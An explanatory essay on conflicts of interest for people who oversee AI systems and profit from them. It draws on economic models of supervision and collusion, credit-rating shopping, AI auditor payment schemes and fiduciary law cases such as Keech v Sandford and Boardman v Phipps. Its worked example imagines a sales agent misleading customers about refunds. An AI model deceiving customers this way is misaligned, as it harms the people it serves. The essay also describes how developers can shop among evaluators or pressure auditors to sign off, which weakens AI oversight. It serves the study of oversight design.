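# Conflicts of interest when AI overseers profit from the systems they supervise

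## Who oversees AI systems and how they are paid

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually assign people to monitor the systems and step in when something goes wrong. At a hospital, a radiologist reviews the scans that a diagnostic program has flagged. At an AI company, a safety team tests a new model and advises on whether to release it. Many of these people earn their living, directly or indirectly, from the systems they oversee, so a decision to stop a system can cost them money. Similar arrangements existed long before AI. Accountants audit the companies that hire them, and court-appointed guardians take their fees from the estates they manage. Most of the evidence on how such pay affects overseers' judgement comes from these older cases.

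An overseer is a person or body whose job is to watch a system, judge it, and stop or correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight in terms of monitoring and intervening, where intervening includes anything from correcting a single output to halting a process or retraining the system. Several people often share this work. One corrects outputs as they appear, another looks for trends over weeks and orders a redesign, and a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts.

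An overseer who can stop an AI system will not necessarily do so. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) name four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what the system does, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Pay mostly affects intentions, and Sterz and colleagues mention conflicting interests as one reason this condition may not be met. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concentrates on the other conditions. In the July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand, override and halt them, but it does not address how those people are paid.

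### Conflict of interest, bias and corruption

An overseer has a conflict of interest when their own gain could sway a judgement they owe to someone else, whether or not it does. The standard account comes from medicine. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a committee of the US Institute of Medicine divided the concept into three parts: a primary interest, such as the welfare of patients; a secondary interest, such as the doctor's income; and circumstances that create a risk of the secondary interest weighing too heavily. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and the committee did not object to doctors earning money. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applies a similar test to public officials, asking whether their private interests "could improperly influence" their work.

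Unlike a conflict of interest, bias is a shift in judgement that has already happened. To prove it, a researcher normally has to compare how overseers with and without the conflict judge similar cases. Corruption is the knowing abuse of a position for gain. A conflict of interest is "not ipso facto corruption", in the words of an OECD recommendation, though a badly managed one can lead to it. An honest reviewer with a stake in a system's earnings therefore has a conflict from the day she signs her contract, even if she never shows any bias. If she does, she may sincerely believe that she decided every case on its merits. The National Academies committee found research suggesting that people can be influenced in this way without being aware of it.

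People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that critics should look at their decisions instead of their finances. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that seriously trying to do so would be intrusive, and that people competent to judge a decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The last problem is acute for AI oversight, because a risky system that a reviewer allows to run will cause no visible harm in most weeks.

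### Five forms of pay

Suppose a reviewer has the power to halt an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps. The agent handles sales for an online shop and earns the shop $70,000 a week. The reviewer finds signs that the agent has been misleading customers about refunds. She can let it run or halt it for a week and investigate. The figures are invented, and only the terms of her pay differ between the rows.

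| Form of pay | Her terms | Effect of a one-week halt on her income |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | $2,000 a week | None |
| Hourly fee | $100 an hour; the investigation takes 30 extra hours | She gains $3,000 |
| Percentage of assets held | 1% a year of the $5 million in the agent's account | Her yearly fee falls by $700, because the account is $70,000 smaller |
| Share of output | 5% of what the agent earns | She loses $3,500 |
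| Fee from the checked party | $50,000 a year from the shop, which can replace her | None this year; an expected loss of $10,000 if the halt makes her replacement 20 percentage points likelier |

A fixed salary influences a reviewer's decision less than other forms of pay. Similarly, *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* lists a weaker incentive to overtreat among the advantages of paying doctors by salary. But a salary gives the reviewer no reason to look hard for problems, and she has less work when she finds none. Employers can also bias a salaried reviewer by setting targets. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, and such a target gives a reviewer a motive to approve the agent's actions even though her salary stays the same.

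An hourly fee also pays for time, but here the number of hours depends partly on what she reports. It rewards her for opening an investigation and prolonging it, but not for shutting the agent down for good, because that ends the work. Hourly pay is common among fiduciaries, people legally bound to use a power for someone else's benefit. Draft fee guidelines from the Arizona Courts call it the typical basis for fees. The Wisconsin Legislature lets a judge set a guardian's pay by the hour, as a monthly stipend or on any other reasonable basis, and lists the guardian's conflicts of interest among the factors to weigh.

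When she is paid a percentage of the assets in the agent's account, the halt hardly affects her fee, but refunds do. If the investigation ends with the shop paying $1 million back to customers from that account, her fee drops by $10,000 a year, so she has an incentive to keep the money there. Investment advisers are often paid this way, and a model disclosure form from the SEC, the US securities regulator, includes a statement to clients that the adviser has an incentive to increase the assets in the account.

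If she is paid a share of output, she loses income as soon as she halts the agent, in proportion to the length of the halt. A permanent shutdown would cost her $182,000 a year. These terms reward her for letting the agent run when the evidence is unclear and for approving any change that raises its sales. Output-based pay is pay that rises with what the supervised party produces or earns, including commissions, revenue shares and equity. Equity puts more of her money at stake than the 5% in the table does, because a company's share price reflects earnings that investors expect for years ahead. A short halt that exposes a deep fault can cost a shareholder much more than one week's income. But a shareholder also loses money if the agent ruins the shop, so she has a financial reason to prevent harm that will come back to the company, though not harm that only affects customers.

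A reviewer's incentives depend on which output her pay is tied to. *Paying for prevention in clinical practice* describes the physician to the royal court of Siam, who around 1900 received a fixed fee for every day that members of the royal family were well. A reviewer paid this way would earn money for each day that the AI agent she supervised harmed nobody. According to the paper, doctors are seldom paid like this because health has many causes besides the doctor, and because doctors would favour the patients most likely to do well. A reviewer would likewise prefer to supervise agents that are unlikely to cause harm, and she would have a motive to leave incidents out of the log.

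In client-paid oversight, the party being checked chooses and pays its checker. Here, that party is the shop that runs the agent. Because the shop decides whether to renew the overseer's contract, she has an incentive to report findings it will accept. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, and note that the bias may be unconscious. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, two of whom reported financial pressure on auditors to sign off compliance. These two reports suggest that some people in the industry notice the pressure, but they are far too few to measure it.

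Real contracts mix these forms. A salary from the shop, for instance, puts some of the same pressure on her as a client's fee, because the shop can dismiss her. Health economists have looked for a neutral way to pay doctors for decades without finding one. James Robinson, in an article that Gray (2001) introduced in the *Milbank Quarterly*, called fee-for-service, salary and capitation (a flat sum per patient) "the three worst mechanisms" for paying physicians. He saw advantages in blending them, and also stressed factors other than pay, such as how organisations select and promote their doctors.

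### The overseers and their pay

The overseers closest to the most powerful systems are the safety staff and directors of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues describe a "structural conflict of interest" in these companies. The same firm competes on capability, speed and market position and also decides when its own system is too risky to release, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Equity adds a personal stake. So many experts on frontier AI hold shares in frontier developers that Brundage and colleagues would not bar all of them from auditing, because too few qualified people might remain. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Directors rank above the safety staff, and their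 powers and shareholdings vary by company.

Outside evaluators test models and company practices. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI auditors into three groups: the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and independent outsiders such as public bodies and academics. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field probably has a few hundred full-time people. Its money comes mostly from philanthropy and from the developers themselves. An evaluator who takes no fee can still have a conflict of interest, because developers take part voluntarily and decide who sees the next model. Evaluators who publish an unwelcome finding may lose the access they need for their work. Several proposals would add government-licensed private verifiers.

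Firms that use AI have their own reviewers, such as radiologists, recruiters and customer-service managers. Few of them earn a commission on the system's output, but their duties can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must keep a hiring system fair but also invite only the best candidates. Her only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. In the National Academies committee's terms, this is closer to a conflict of obligation, which is a clash between two duties. It becomes a conflict of interest if her bonus depends on how the new recruits perform.

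The last kind of overseer is mainly hypothetical. Some writers have proposed trustees who would hold money or make decisions on behalf of an AI system, much as a court-appointed guardian does for a ward. Such a trustee would presumably need an income, and the system's earnings are the obvious source.

### Who can be hurt

If the reviewer lets the shop's agent run, the harm falls on the customers it misleads. They represent the public, who have no say in her contract and may not know she exists. A more dangerous system could cause losses far larger than a refund.

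The AI agent may also be harmed if it has interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it. An overseer who receives a share of the agent's earnings can profit from working it in ways that are bad for it, and a trustee paid a percentage of the agent's assets earns more by never spending them on its behalf.

Older institutions each developed around one of these dangers. Auditors are appointed to protect investors, neighbours and customers from a company, not for the company's sake, while courts appoint guardians to protect the ward. Auditing's record is therefore mainly evidence about the danger to the public, and guardianship's about the danger to the supervised party. A safeguard against one danger can be useless against the other, or make it worse. For example, halting and retraining the shop's agent might be good for the customers but bad for the agent, if anything can be bad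 for it. An overseer with duties to both would face a conflict of obligation even if she were unpaid.

### Limits of the comparison with human cases

The human cases are more informative about the overseer, who is still a person or an organisation that needs income, than about the party being supervised.

An AI model is a file, so its developer can run as many copies as the hardware allows. An overseer can test one copy in the same situation a thousand times before deciding whether to halt the others, which no guardian can do with a ward. Copying also multiplies the money at stake, because a share of the model's earnings can cover every copy, and a single decision can halt them all.

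A developer can also record everything a model reads and writes, while a guardian sees only part of a ward's life. Full records should make a conflicted overseer easier to catch, because someone else can later check what information she had. However, Gaube and colleagues point out that transparency does not ensure meaningful understanding, and that people are poorly suited to monitoring passively for long periods. Outside evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them.

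A developer can retrain a model until it stops objecting to a task. Guardians may pressure or mislead their wards, but they have no comparable way to rewrite what a ward wants. An overseer who profits from the task would have a reason to ask for this retraining. The model's silence would then be weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and its complaints would also be hard to interpret, because training shapes both.

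Philosophers and scientists also disagree about whether any AI system has interests. This question does not arise in guardianship law, because the ward is a person. Even if AI systems have no interests, guardianship cases show how people make decisions when their income comes from someone who cannot easily complain or dismiss them, but the AI system would not be harmed as a ward is.

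## What economic theory predicts when an overseer shares in the output

Economists treat oversight as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose work it cannot fully observe. The agent in their models is usually an employee or contractor, but the models are useful here because they show which features of a contract push an overseer to stop a system too rarely, stop it too often, or not check it at all.

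### A monitor who keeps the surplus

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made the classic argument for output-based pay in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They imagined men lifting heavy cargo into trucks together. Anyone can count the loaded trucks, but the count doesn't show how much each man lifted. A man who slacks gets the full benefit of his own slacking but shares the lost output with the whole crew, so everyone slacks more than he would if he worked alone. The crew could hire a monitor, but the monitor might slack too, so Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor keep whatever remains after the others are paid their agreed wages.

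Suppose a crew of ten produces $10,000 of output a week, each worker earns $900, and the monitor keeps the remaining $1,000. If she fails to notice slacking that reduces output by $500, her income halves, whereas on a fixed wage she would lose nothing. Because she bears the loss from her own carelessness, nobody needs to watch her.

Later models keep this idea but account for the supervisor's dislike of risk. *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, found that a principal would give a supervisor the organisation's whole profit if the supervisor did not mind risk. Most people do mind it, so the best contract weakens the incentive somewhat to make pay steadier.

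The argument applies to an AI overseer only when the fault she is looking for reduces output, such as a sales agent crashing or quoting the wrong prices. Alchian and Demsetz's monitor would gain nothing by stopping her crew from dropping crates on passers-by, unless the passers-by could sue.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

An example with invented figures shows how far apart the overseer's interest and the public's can be. Letting an AI agent run is worth $1 million (V) to its owner. With probability p, the agent does $20 million of harm (H) to outsiders, who receive no compensation. The overseer gets a 5% share (s) of the value, so she earns $50,000 if the agent runs. If harm occurs, there is a 20% chance (d) that investigators trace it to her decision, in which case she pays a $500,000 penalty (F).

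Before she knows whether harm will occur, her expected penalty is p × 20% × $500,000, or p × $100,000. She gains by stopping the agent only when p·d·F > s·V, which means at a risk above 50%. Counting both the owner's gain and the outsiders' loss, society is better off stopping the agent when p·H > V, which means at a risk above 5%. At risks between 5% and 50%, she expects to profit from letting the agent run even though the expected harm exceeds the benefit. At 30%, for example, she expects to make $20,000, while the expected harm is $6 million and the benefit is $1 million.

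If the company had to compensate the victims in full, and her share covered losses as well as gains, the two thresholds would be equal even without a penalty. Her income would be 5% of V − p·H, which turns negative once the risk passes 5%. The harm would in effect be part of the output, so Alchian and Demsetz's argument would apply again. But victims do not always know who harmed them, and a company cannot pay more than it has. If it could pay at most $5 million, she would not stop the agent until the risk passed 20%.

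A large enough penalty on the overseer can have the same effect as compensation. The thresholds are equal when d·F = s·H, meaning that the penalty she expects once harm has occurred equals her share of that harm, here 5% of $20 million, or $1 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be $5 million, which is a hundred times what she stood to earn and more than most individuals could pay. Better detection alone would not be enough, because a $500,000 penalty would lower her threshold only to 10% even if investigators caught her every time. Cutting her share from 5% to 0.5% would lower the threshold to 5% with the same $500,000 penalty and a 20% chance of being caught.

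Detection may also be harder with AI than with older technologies. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring and enforcement might not work well on AI agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. If the chance of tracing harm to the overseer were 2% instead of 20%, her expected penalty would be only $10,000 even if harm were certain, and she would never stop the agent.

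### Overseers who face only penalties

Removing the share but keeping the penalty produces the opposite mistake. An overseer on flat pay gains nothing when the agent runs and may lose $500,000 if it does harm, so her best choice is to stop it whenever there is any risk. At a risk of 1%, stopping the agent costs someone else $1 million and avoids an expected $200,000 of harm. She also has no reason to investigate, since stopping the agent already protects her. Drug regulators face a similar imbalance, because patients injured by an approved drug are more visible than those who would have benefited from a drug still awaiting approval.

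With flat pay and no penalty, the overseer has no reason to look for problems except conscience or professional pride. The table compares her thresholds under different terms, with the chance of detection held at 20%.

| Overseer's terms | Risk above which she gains by stopping the agent |
|---|---|
| 5% share, no penalty | She never gains |
| 5% share, $500,000 penalty | 50% |
| 5% share, $5 million penalty | 5%, the same as society |
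| 0.5% share, $500,000 penalty | 5%, the same as society |
| Flat pay, $500,000 penalty | Any risk above zero |
| Flat pay, no penalty | She neither gains nor loses |

The terms also affect how much she would spend to learn the risk. Suppose she believes the risk is 10%, and a test would tell her for certain whether the agent will do harm. The test is worth $1.9 million to society on average, compared with letting the agent run untested, because in one case out of ten it prevents $20 million of harm and loses $1 million in value. To an overseer with a 5% share and a $500,000 penalty, the same test is worth $5,000. If the penalty applied only to overseers who knew of the danger, the test would leave her $5,000 worse off.

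The same reasoning applies to an overseer without a formal share, because any private loss from stopping the agent can take the place of s·V. In the earlier refund example, the reviewer paid by the client expected to lose $10,000 if she halted the agent, because the shop might replace her. With the same $500,000 penalty and 20% chance of detection, she would stop it only if the risk were above 10%.

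### The price of an honest report

Someone may also create such a loss on purpose by offering the overseer money to stay silent. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models this with a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. A University of Oslo lecture note, *Lecture 4. Supervision, Collusion and Delegation*, gives a short version, which is easier to follow with dollar figures added.

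The principal needs a job done. The agent, here a contractor, is equally likely to have a cost of zero or $100,000, and only he knows which. The principal values the job so highly that she offers $100,000 every time to be sure he accepts, so half the time he is paid $100,000 for work that cost him nothing.

The principal can hire a supervisor to look into the agent's costs. When costs are low, the supervisor finds proof 80% of the time, and when they are high, the supervisor finds nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it. Since costs are low in half of jobs, proof turns up in 40% of them, and each time it lets the principal pay nothing instead of $100,000. Honest supervision therefore saves the principal an average of $40,000 a job, or $35,000 after paying the supervisor, if the supervisor would work for $5,000.

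The contractor, however, would pay up to $100,000 to keep the proof hidden. A bribe is usually worth less to the person who receives it than to the person who pays it, because it is risky to accept and awkward to spend. If the supervisor values a bribe at half its face value, the contractor's highest offer is worth $50,000 to her. The principal can match that by paying her $50,000 whenever she produces proof. These rewards average $20,000 a job and replace her $5,000 wage, so the principal's gain from supervision drops from $35,000 to $20,000. The possibility of bribery therefore costs the principal $15,000 a job, even though the contractor never pays a bribe.

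She could avoid this cost by charging the supervisor $20,000 upfront for the job, which the supervisor would, on average, earn back in rewards. This works only if the supervisor has savings and can tolerate risk.

The reward needed to keep a supervisor honest depends on how much of its value a bribe keeps. If a bribe kept all its value, the principal would have to pay $100,000 for each proof, which is everything the proof saved her, and the supervisor would not be worth hiring. An illegal cash bribe may lose half its value, but a renewed contract, a later job or a grant of shares is usually legal and loses much less. An AI agent normally has no money to offer, so the company that earns from it takes the contractor's place. A revenue share then works like a payment for silence already written into the overseer's contract. In the example above, leaving the penalty aside, anyone who wanted the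 overseer to stop a dangerous agent would have to offer her at least $50,000. Tirole's principal can make such an offer because she writes the supervisor's contract, which the public usually cannot do.

A company can also pay an overseer to stop monitoring before the overseer has found anything. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added such payments to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Testing an AI system for rare and serious faults is often expensive and unlikely to find any, so the danger may be harder to ignore there. Such a payment would also leave no suppressed finding for an investigator to discover.

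### Work that is hard to measure

Tirole's supervisor produces proof that the principal can see and reward, but much of an overseer's work produces no such proof. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) showed what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job but not another. Its opening example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach what the tests covered. Some teachers cheated. In 1989, one in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

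In the simplest case, a worker divides her effort between two tasks that tire her equally. Her wage is a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured success at each task. If one rate is higher, she puts all her effort into that task, because an hour there is no more tiring and earns more. When the employer cannot measure the second task, its rate has to be zero, and any reward for the first leads her to abandon the second. If the employer needs both, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the first task is perfectly measurable and the worker does not mind risk.

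An AI overseer's job fits this pattern. Her employer can measure revenue, uptime and the number of outputs she clears in a day, but not the harm she prevents, because harm that never happens leaves no record. The productivity targets described earlier would therefore also draw her attention away from preventing harm, even if nobody intended them to.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage assumes that the worker is willing to do some work without extra pay, an assumption the worked example above left out. The fixed wage then leaves her free to divide that work sensibly among her tasks. An overseer who finds searching for faults tedious or unpleasant may do very little of it on a fixed wage.

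Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested ways to change the job instead of the pay. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. At an AI company, an operations manager could earn a bonus for keeping a system running while someone on a fixed salary decided when to stop it. An employer can also restrict what workers do on the side. They found that these restrictions should be strictest where performance in the main job is hardest to measure, because the employer cannot use a bonus to compete with outside rewards. They had personal business during working hours in mind, but the same reasoning supports barring overseers from holding shares in the companies they check.

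### Checkers chosen by their clients

Economists examined client-paid oversight closely after 2007 and 2008, when many complex securities with top credit ratings collapsed. The companies that issued them had chosen and paid the rating agencies.

A developer that can choose which evaluations to publish can distort the result even when every evaluator is honest. In a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp, each rating agency makes an unbiased forecast, but the issuer can shop for ratings. Suppose the true risk of an AI system is 10%, and honest evaluators are equally likely to estimate it at 5% or 15%, so their estimates are correct on average. If the developer hires two evaluators and publishes only the lower estimate, the published figure will be 5% three times out of four and will average 7.5%. If each estimate were off by only one percentage point, the published figure would average 9.5%. Skreta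 and Veldkamp argued that growing complexity inflated credit ratings in this way, because agencies disagree more about complicated assets, which gives issuers more to gain from shopping. This would help explain why ratings became inflated only recently, although issuers had paid for them since the 1970s.

Investors who knew that issuers shopped for ratings could correct for it. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) therefore models a market in which some investors take ratings at face value and agencies can lie. An agency examines an investment and shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. An agency that finds bad news can report it and probably earn nothing, or call the investment good and collect the fee. If the investment later defaults, the agency's reputation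 suffers.

Suppose the agency's evidence is right 90% of the time and a bad investment defaults 20% of the time. If the agency rates an investment "good" when its evidence indicates the opposite, the investment will default in 18% of cases. The agency therefore profits from lying whenever its fee exceeds 18% of what it would lose in reputation after a default. The overseer in the worked example makes the same calculation, with her share in place of the fee and the penalty in place of the damage to reputation.

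Investors who trust ratings pay more for a highly rated security, which makes a good rating more valuable to the issuer. Bolton and colleagues therefore expected ratings to be most inflated in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose the agency. They also expected agencies to favour large and repeat clients, and data on ratings of complex securities support this. More accurate rating methods had no clear effect on inflation, because they make a good rating more valuable but also make a false one easier to catch.

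Bolton and colleagues found that the market worked better with one rating agency than with two over a broad range of assumptions. In a two-period version of the model, where an agency's future profits determined the value of its reputation, this held under all assumptions. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gave the issuer another chance at a favourable rating. A developer that can choose among several evaluators might gain in the same way, if it can keep unfavourable reports private and some readers take the published ones at face value.

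Under one remedy drawn from the model, issuers pay before they see the rating, so the agency no longer earns more by inflating it. Issuers could still commission several ratings and publish only the best, so Bolton and colleagues would also require every rating to be disclosed. An upfront fee, like any flat payment, doesn't depend on how carefully the agency works, so they thought regulators might also need to oversee agencies' methods.

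### A model of paying AI auditors

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to AI auditors, asking how a government could pay for good audits when it cannot tell good auditors from poor ones in advance. In their model, good auditing costs an auditor one unit more than poor auditing. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding whether to cut corners. Over time, auditors copy the highest-earning auditors, and companies copy the highest-earning companies.

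Bova and colleagues found that paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch fails. Companies behave safely in front of a good auditor, so she catches nobody and loses what she spent on better methods. A poor auditor catches nobody either but has spent nothing. Auditors therefore learn not to spend on better methods, and companies go back to cutting corners. Bounties also give auditors a reason to exaggerate or invent violations.

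The alternative is to pay every auditor and take the money back from any who missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Bova and colleagues set the payment at 1.2 units per company. A good auditor deters the company from cutting corners, keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 units ahead after costs. With a poor auditor, the company cuts corners, the government finds out, and the auditor has to return the money. Good auditing is more profitable as long as the payment exceeds its extra cost. The scheme broke down when bounties made up 20% of the money.

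Paying auditors to be more vigilant did not always improve outcomes. In the model, cutting corners speeds up development but risks a disaster, and society prefers speed, roughly, when the speed advantage multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster is greater than one. Bova and colleagues' example, based on large language models, has a fourfold speed advantage and a 50% risk of disaster. The product is two, so strict audits would mainly hold back development that society wanted, which they call overregulation. Larger payments increased overregulation, because auditors kept investing in enforcement even where it improved safety too little to justify the delay. A government regulator with the same detection rate deterred more unsafe behaviour than private auditors but caused far more overregulation, because it kept enforcing where auditors would have stopped.

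A 50% risk of disaster can look acceptable in this calculation only because the company that causes the disaster bears all the loss. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders equal to about 20% of society's benefit from getting the technology early, overregulation stopped being an important concern, and larger payments to auditors became worthwhile. Their warning about overregulation is therefore weaker for systems that could seriously harm the public than for those that mainly endanger their own makers.

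The scheme also needs a government that can independently find faults the auditors missed, which is hard when those faults are new or slow to appear. It worked less well in the model with 10 AI companies than with 50, and only a few companies build the most capable models. Bova and colleagues also considered fining negligent auditors. Large fines drove out poor auditing in the model, but they warned that nobody might want the work if careful auditors also faced a high risk of being fined.

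They did not model companies rewarding auditors for approval, though they noted that such rewards could outweigh anything the government offers. In their figures, a good auditor ends up only 0.2 units ahead of a poor one, so a company that secretly paid lenient auditors more than that could make poor auditing more profitable again.

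## What the law lets a fiduciary earn

When trustees, company directors and guardians stood to gain from their own decisions, English and American judges began with a ban and then made exceptions. An economist would instead adjust an overseer's share until her interest matched the public's. Under the judges' no-conflict rule, a fiduciary must stay out of any position where her own interest might conflict with her duty. Under their no-profit rule, she must hand over anything she gains from her position without permission, even if nobody lost by it.

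### Three cases in which fiduciaries lost their gains

In Keech v Sandford, decided in London in 1726, a trustee held a lease on the profits of a market in trust for a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he could not have enforced the terms against a child, and the trustee then took a new lease for himself. According to Casemine's online copy of the judgment, *Keech v. Sandford*, the Lord Chancellor did not accuse the trustee of fraud, but still ordered him to give the child the lease and all the profits since the renewal. He admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he expected that few children would get their leases renewed if trustees could take them whenever a landlord turned the child down.

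Two centuries later, in *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928), the New York Court of Appeals applied an almost equally strict rule to a business venture. Walter Salmon had leased a Manhattan hotel for 20 years, and Morton Meinhard put up half the money to convert and run it in return for a share of the profits. Salmon alone managed the building. Four months before the lease ended, the landlord offered Salmon a much larger lease that included the neighbouring lots, and he signed it without telling Meinhard. Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that Salmon had very likely acted in good faith, but held that a manager in his position owed his partner "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". He gave Meinhard just under half of the new venture, including its obligations.

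*Phipps v Boardman* (1966), usually cited as Boardman v Phipps (1967), was a House of Lords case about two men who had made money for a trust. The trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. Tom Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of its beneficiaries, concluded that someone had to take control of the company to get the true value of the shares. Mr Fox, an accountant and the most active trustee, would not consider having the trust buy more shares. Hicks, in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, adds that the trust's terms did not permit the purchase and that the trust had no money for it.

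So the two men bought the shares themselves, at their own risk, using what Boardman had learned about the company while representing the trust. They then sold the company's unprofitable parts and paid out the cash to all shareholders. The encyclopedia entry *Boardman v Phipps* puts the trust's gain at £47,000 and the two men's at £75,000.

John Phipps, Tom's brother, sued for his five-eighteenths of their profit, which would be about £21,000 before any allowance for their work. He did not suggest they had been dishonest. He won at trial, unanimously in the Court of Appeal, and by three votes to two in the House of Lords.

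Lord Upjohn, dissenting, regarded the no-profit rule as part of the no-conflict rule. He saw no conflict between the buyers' interests and the trust's, so he thought the buyers owed nothing. Stevens, an Oxford law professor, calls this a mistake because the two rules are separate. In his view, a fiduciary can owe her profit to the beneficiary even when both wanted the same outcome.

### Why judges ask no further

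Under the American "no further inquiry" rule, a beneficiary who shows that a trustee had a personal interest in a transaction with the trust can cancel the transaction, and the court will not ask whether the price was fair. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, attacks the rule but also sets out the reasons judges have given for it. The oldest is that trustees control the trust's records, so a court that required proof of unfairness would miss the trustees who had hidden it well. Lord Hardwicke raised this worry in England in 1747, and Chancellor Kent repeated it in 1816 when he adopted the English rule in New York.

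Another reason is that courts cannot reconstruct what would have happened without the conflict. Meinhard, a wool merchant, would have had little chance of winning the new lease, but that did not excuse Salmon. Cardozo wrote that Meinhard might have offered better terms, found a rich ally or persuaded the landlord to extend the old lease, and that such a "calculus of probabilities" was beyond the court. A reviewer who approved an AI system while holding a stake in it could similarly claim that anyone else would have approved it too. Even if investigators reran the system, they could not learn what she would have decided without the stake.

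The third reason is deterrence, and judges still rely on it. In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), the UK Supreme Court heard an appeal by three men who had diverted a business opportunity from the companies they worked for. They argued that a fiduciary should keep any profit he could have made without breaching his duty. All seven justices rejected the appeal. Lord Briggs, writing for four of them, said the profit rule exists to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, and that the proposed test would weaken the main disincentive, the certainty of having to pay.

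In practice, a fiduciary has to give up a disloyal profit only if she is caught. Suppose a disloyal deal earns a trustee $100,000 and the beneficiary has a 60% chance of discovering it. If the trustee then only has to return the money, she still expects to keep $40,000 on average. Langbein likewise argues that the strict rule can deter too little as well as too much. The incentive would disappear only if a court took more than the profit or the trustee feared for her reputation and future work.

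English courts sometimes take less than the full profit, leaving a disloyal fiduciary an allowance for work and skill, which the UK Supreme Court described as a way to avoid excessive harshness. Mondaq's *Rukhadze judgment a timely reminder of fiduciary duties and the profit rule* (2025) reports that the three men made a net profit of $179 million and had to pay $134 million plus interest. That left them $45 million before interest, a quarter of the profit. XXIV Old Buildings' *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd [2025] UKSC 10*, a note from a set of barristers' chambers, says it is still unclear what this allowance is for and how judges should set it.

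Stevens doubts the deterrence argument. He asks what rule Lord Briggs would want if someone proved that the current one made no difference to how fiduciaries behave. Stevens defends the rule on the ground that a fiduciary who hands over the profit is doing what she ought to do. That defence would survive such a finding, but it is less useful to a designer of AI oversight because it does not imply that banning profits would make overseers more careful.

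### How fiduciaries earn a living anyway

Strictly applied, these rules would leave trustees unpaid, since their fees come out of the beneficiaries' money. English courts accepted that result because they expected trustees to be gentlemen who held family land as a favour and had little to do. Once family wealth consisted mostly of shares and bonds, trustees needed investment skills, and people with those skills wanted to be paid. American law therefore gave trustees a right to reasonable compensation. England kept its old rule in name, but trust documents and legislation now let professional trustees charge.

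The requirement that a trustee's pay be "reasonable" limits how much she takes, but not what the pay rewards. A modest yearly percentage of the trust's assets can qualify, even though it gives her an incentive to keep assets in the trust instead of distributing them.

Other gains need permission, which can come from several people. The person who sets up a trust can authorise a conflict in its terms, or imply permission by choosing a conflicted trustee. Parents often do this when they leave a surviving spouse an income for life and the remainder to the children, and name one of the children as trustee. That child may later receive whatever he withholds from the surviving parent. The law therefore imposes a duty of impartiality, which requires him to give due regard to the interests of both the parent and the children.

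Legislators have authorised whole classes of conflict. For instance, bank trust departments may deposit a trust's cash with their own bank or invest it in the bank's funds. A trustee can also ask a judge to approve a single transaction in advance. The beneficiaries get notice and a chance to object, and the judge decides whether the deal is in their best interest.

A beneficiary can also consent, but the consent counts only if she knew her rights and the important facts that the trustee knew. If the trustee has a personal interest, the terms must also be objectively fair. Consent given by signing a long contract may meet neither condition.

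In all of these exceptions but implied permission, someone other than the fiduciary has looked at the gain and allowed it, and even implied permission comes from the person who chose her. The reviewer with a 5% share of a sales agent's earnings has permission from the shop, which wrote her contract. That would be enough if she owed a duty only to the shop, but the customers whom the agent misleads have not agreed to her share.

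### Who consents for those who cannot

Boardman and Phipps had a good deal of support for their plan. Fox, one of the trustees, testified that he was "only too glad" to see friendly shareholders take over. But another trustee, John and Tom's mother Ethel, was over 80 and senile, and Boardman and Phipps never obtained the informed consent of all the beneficiaries.

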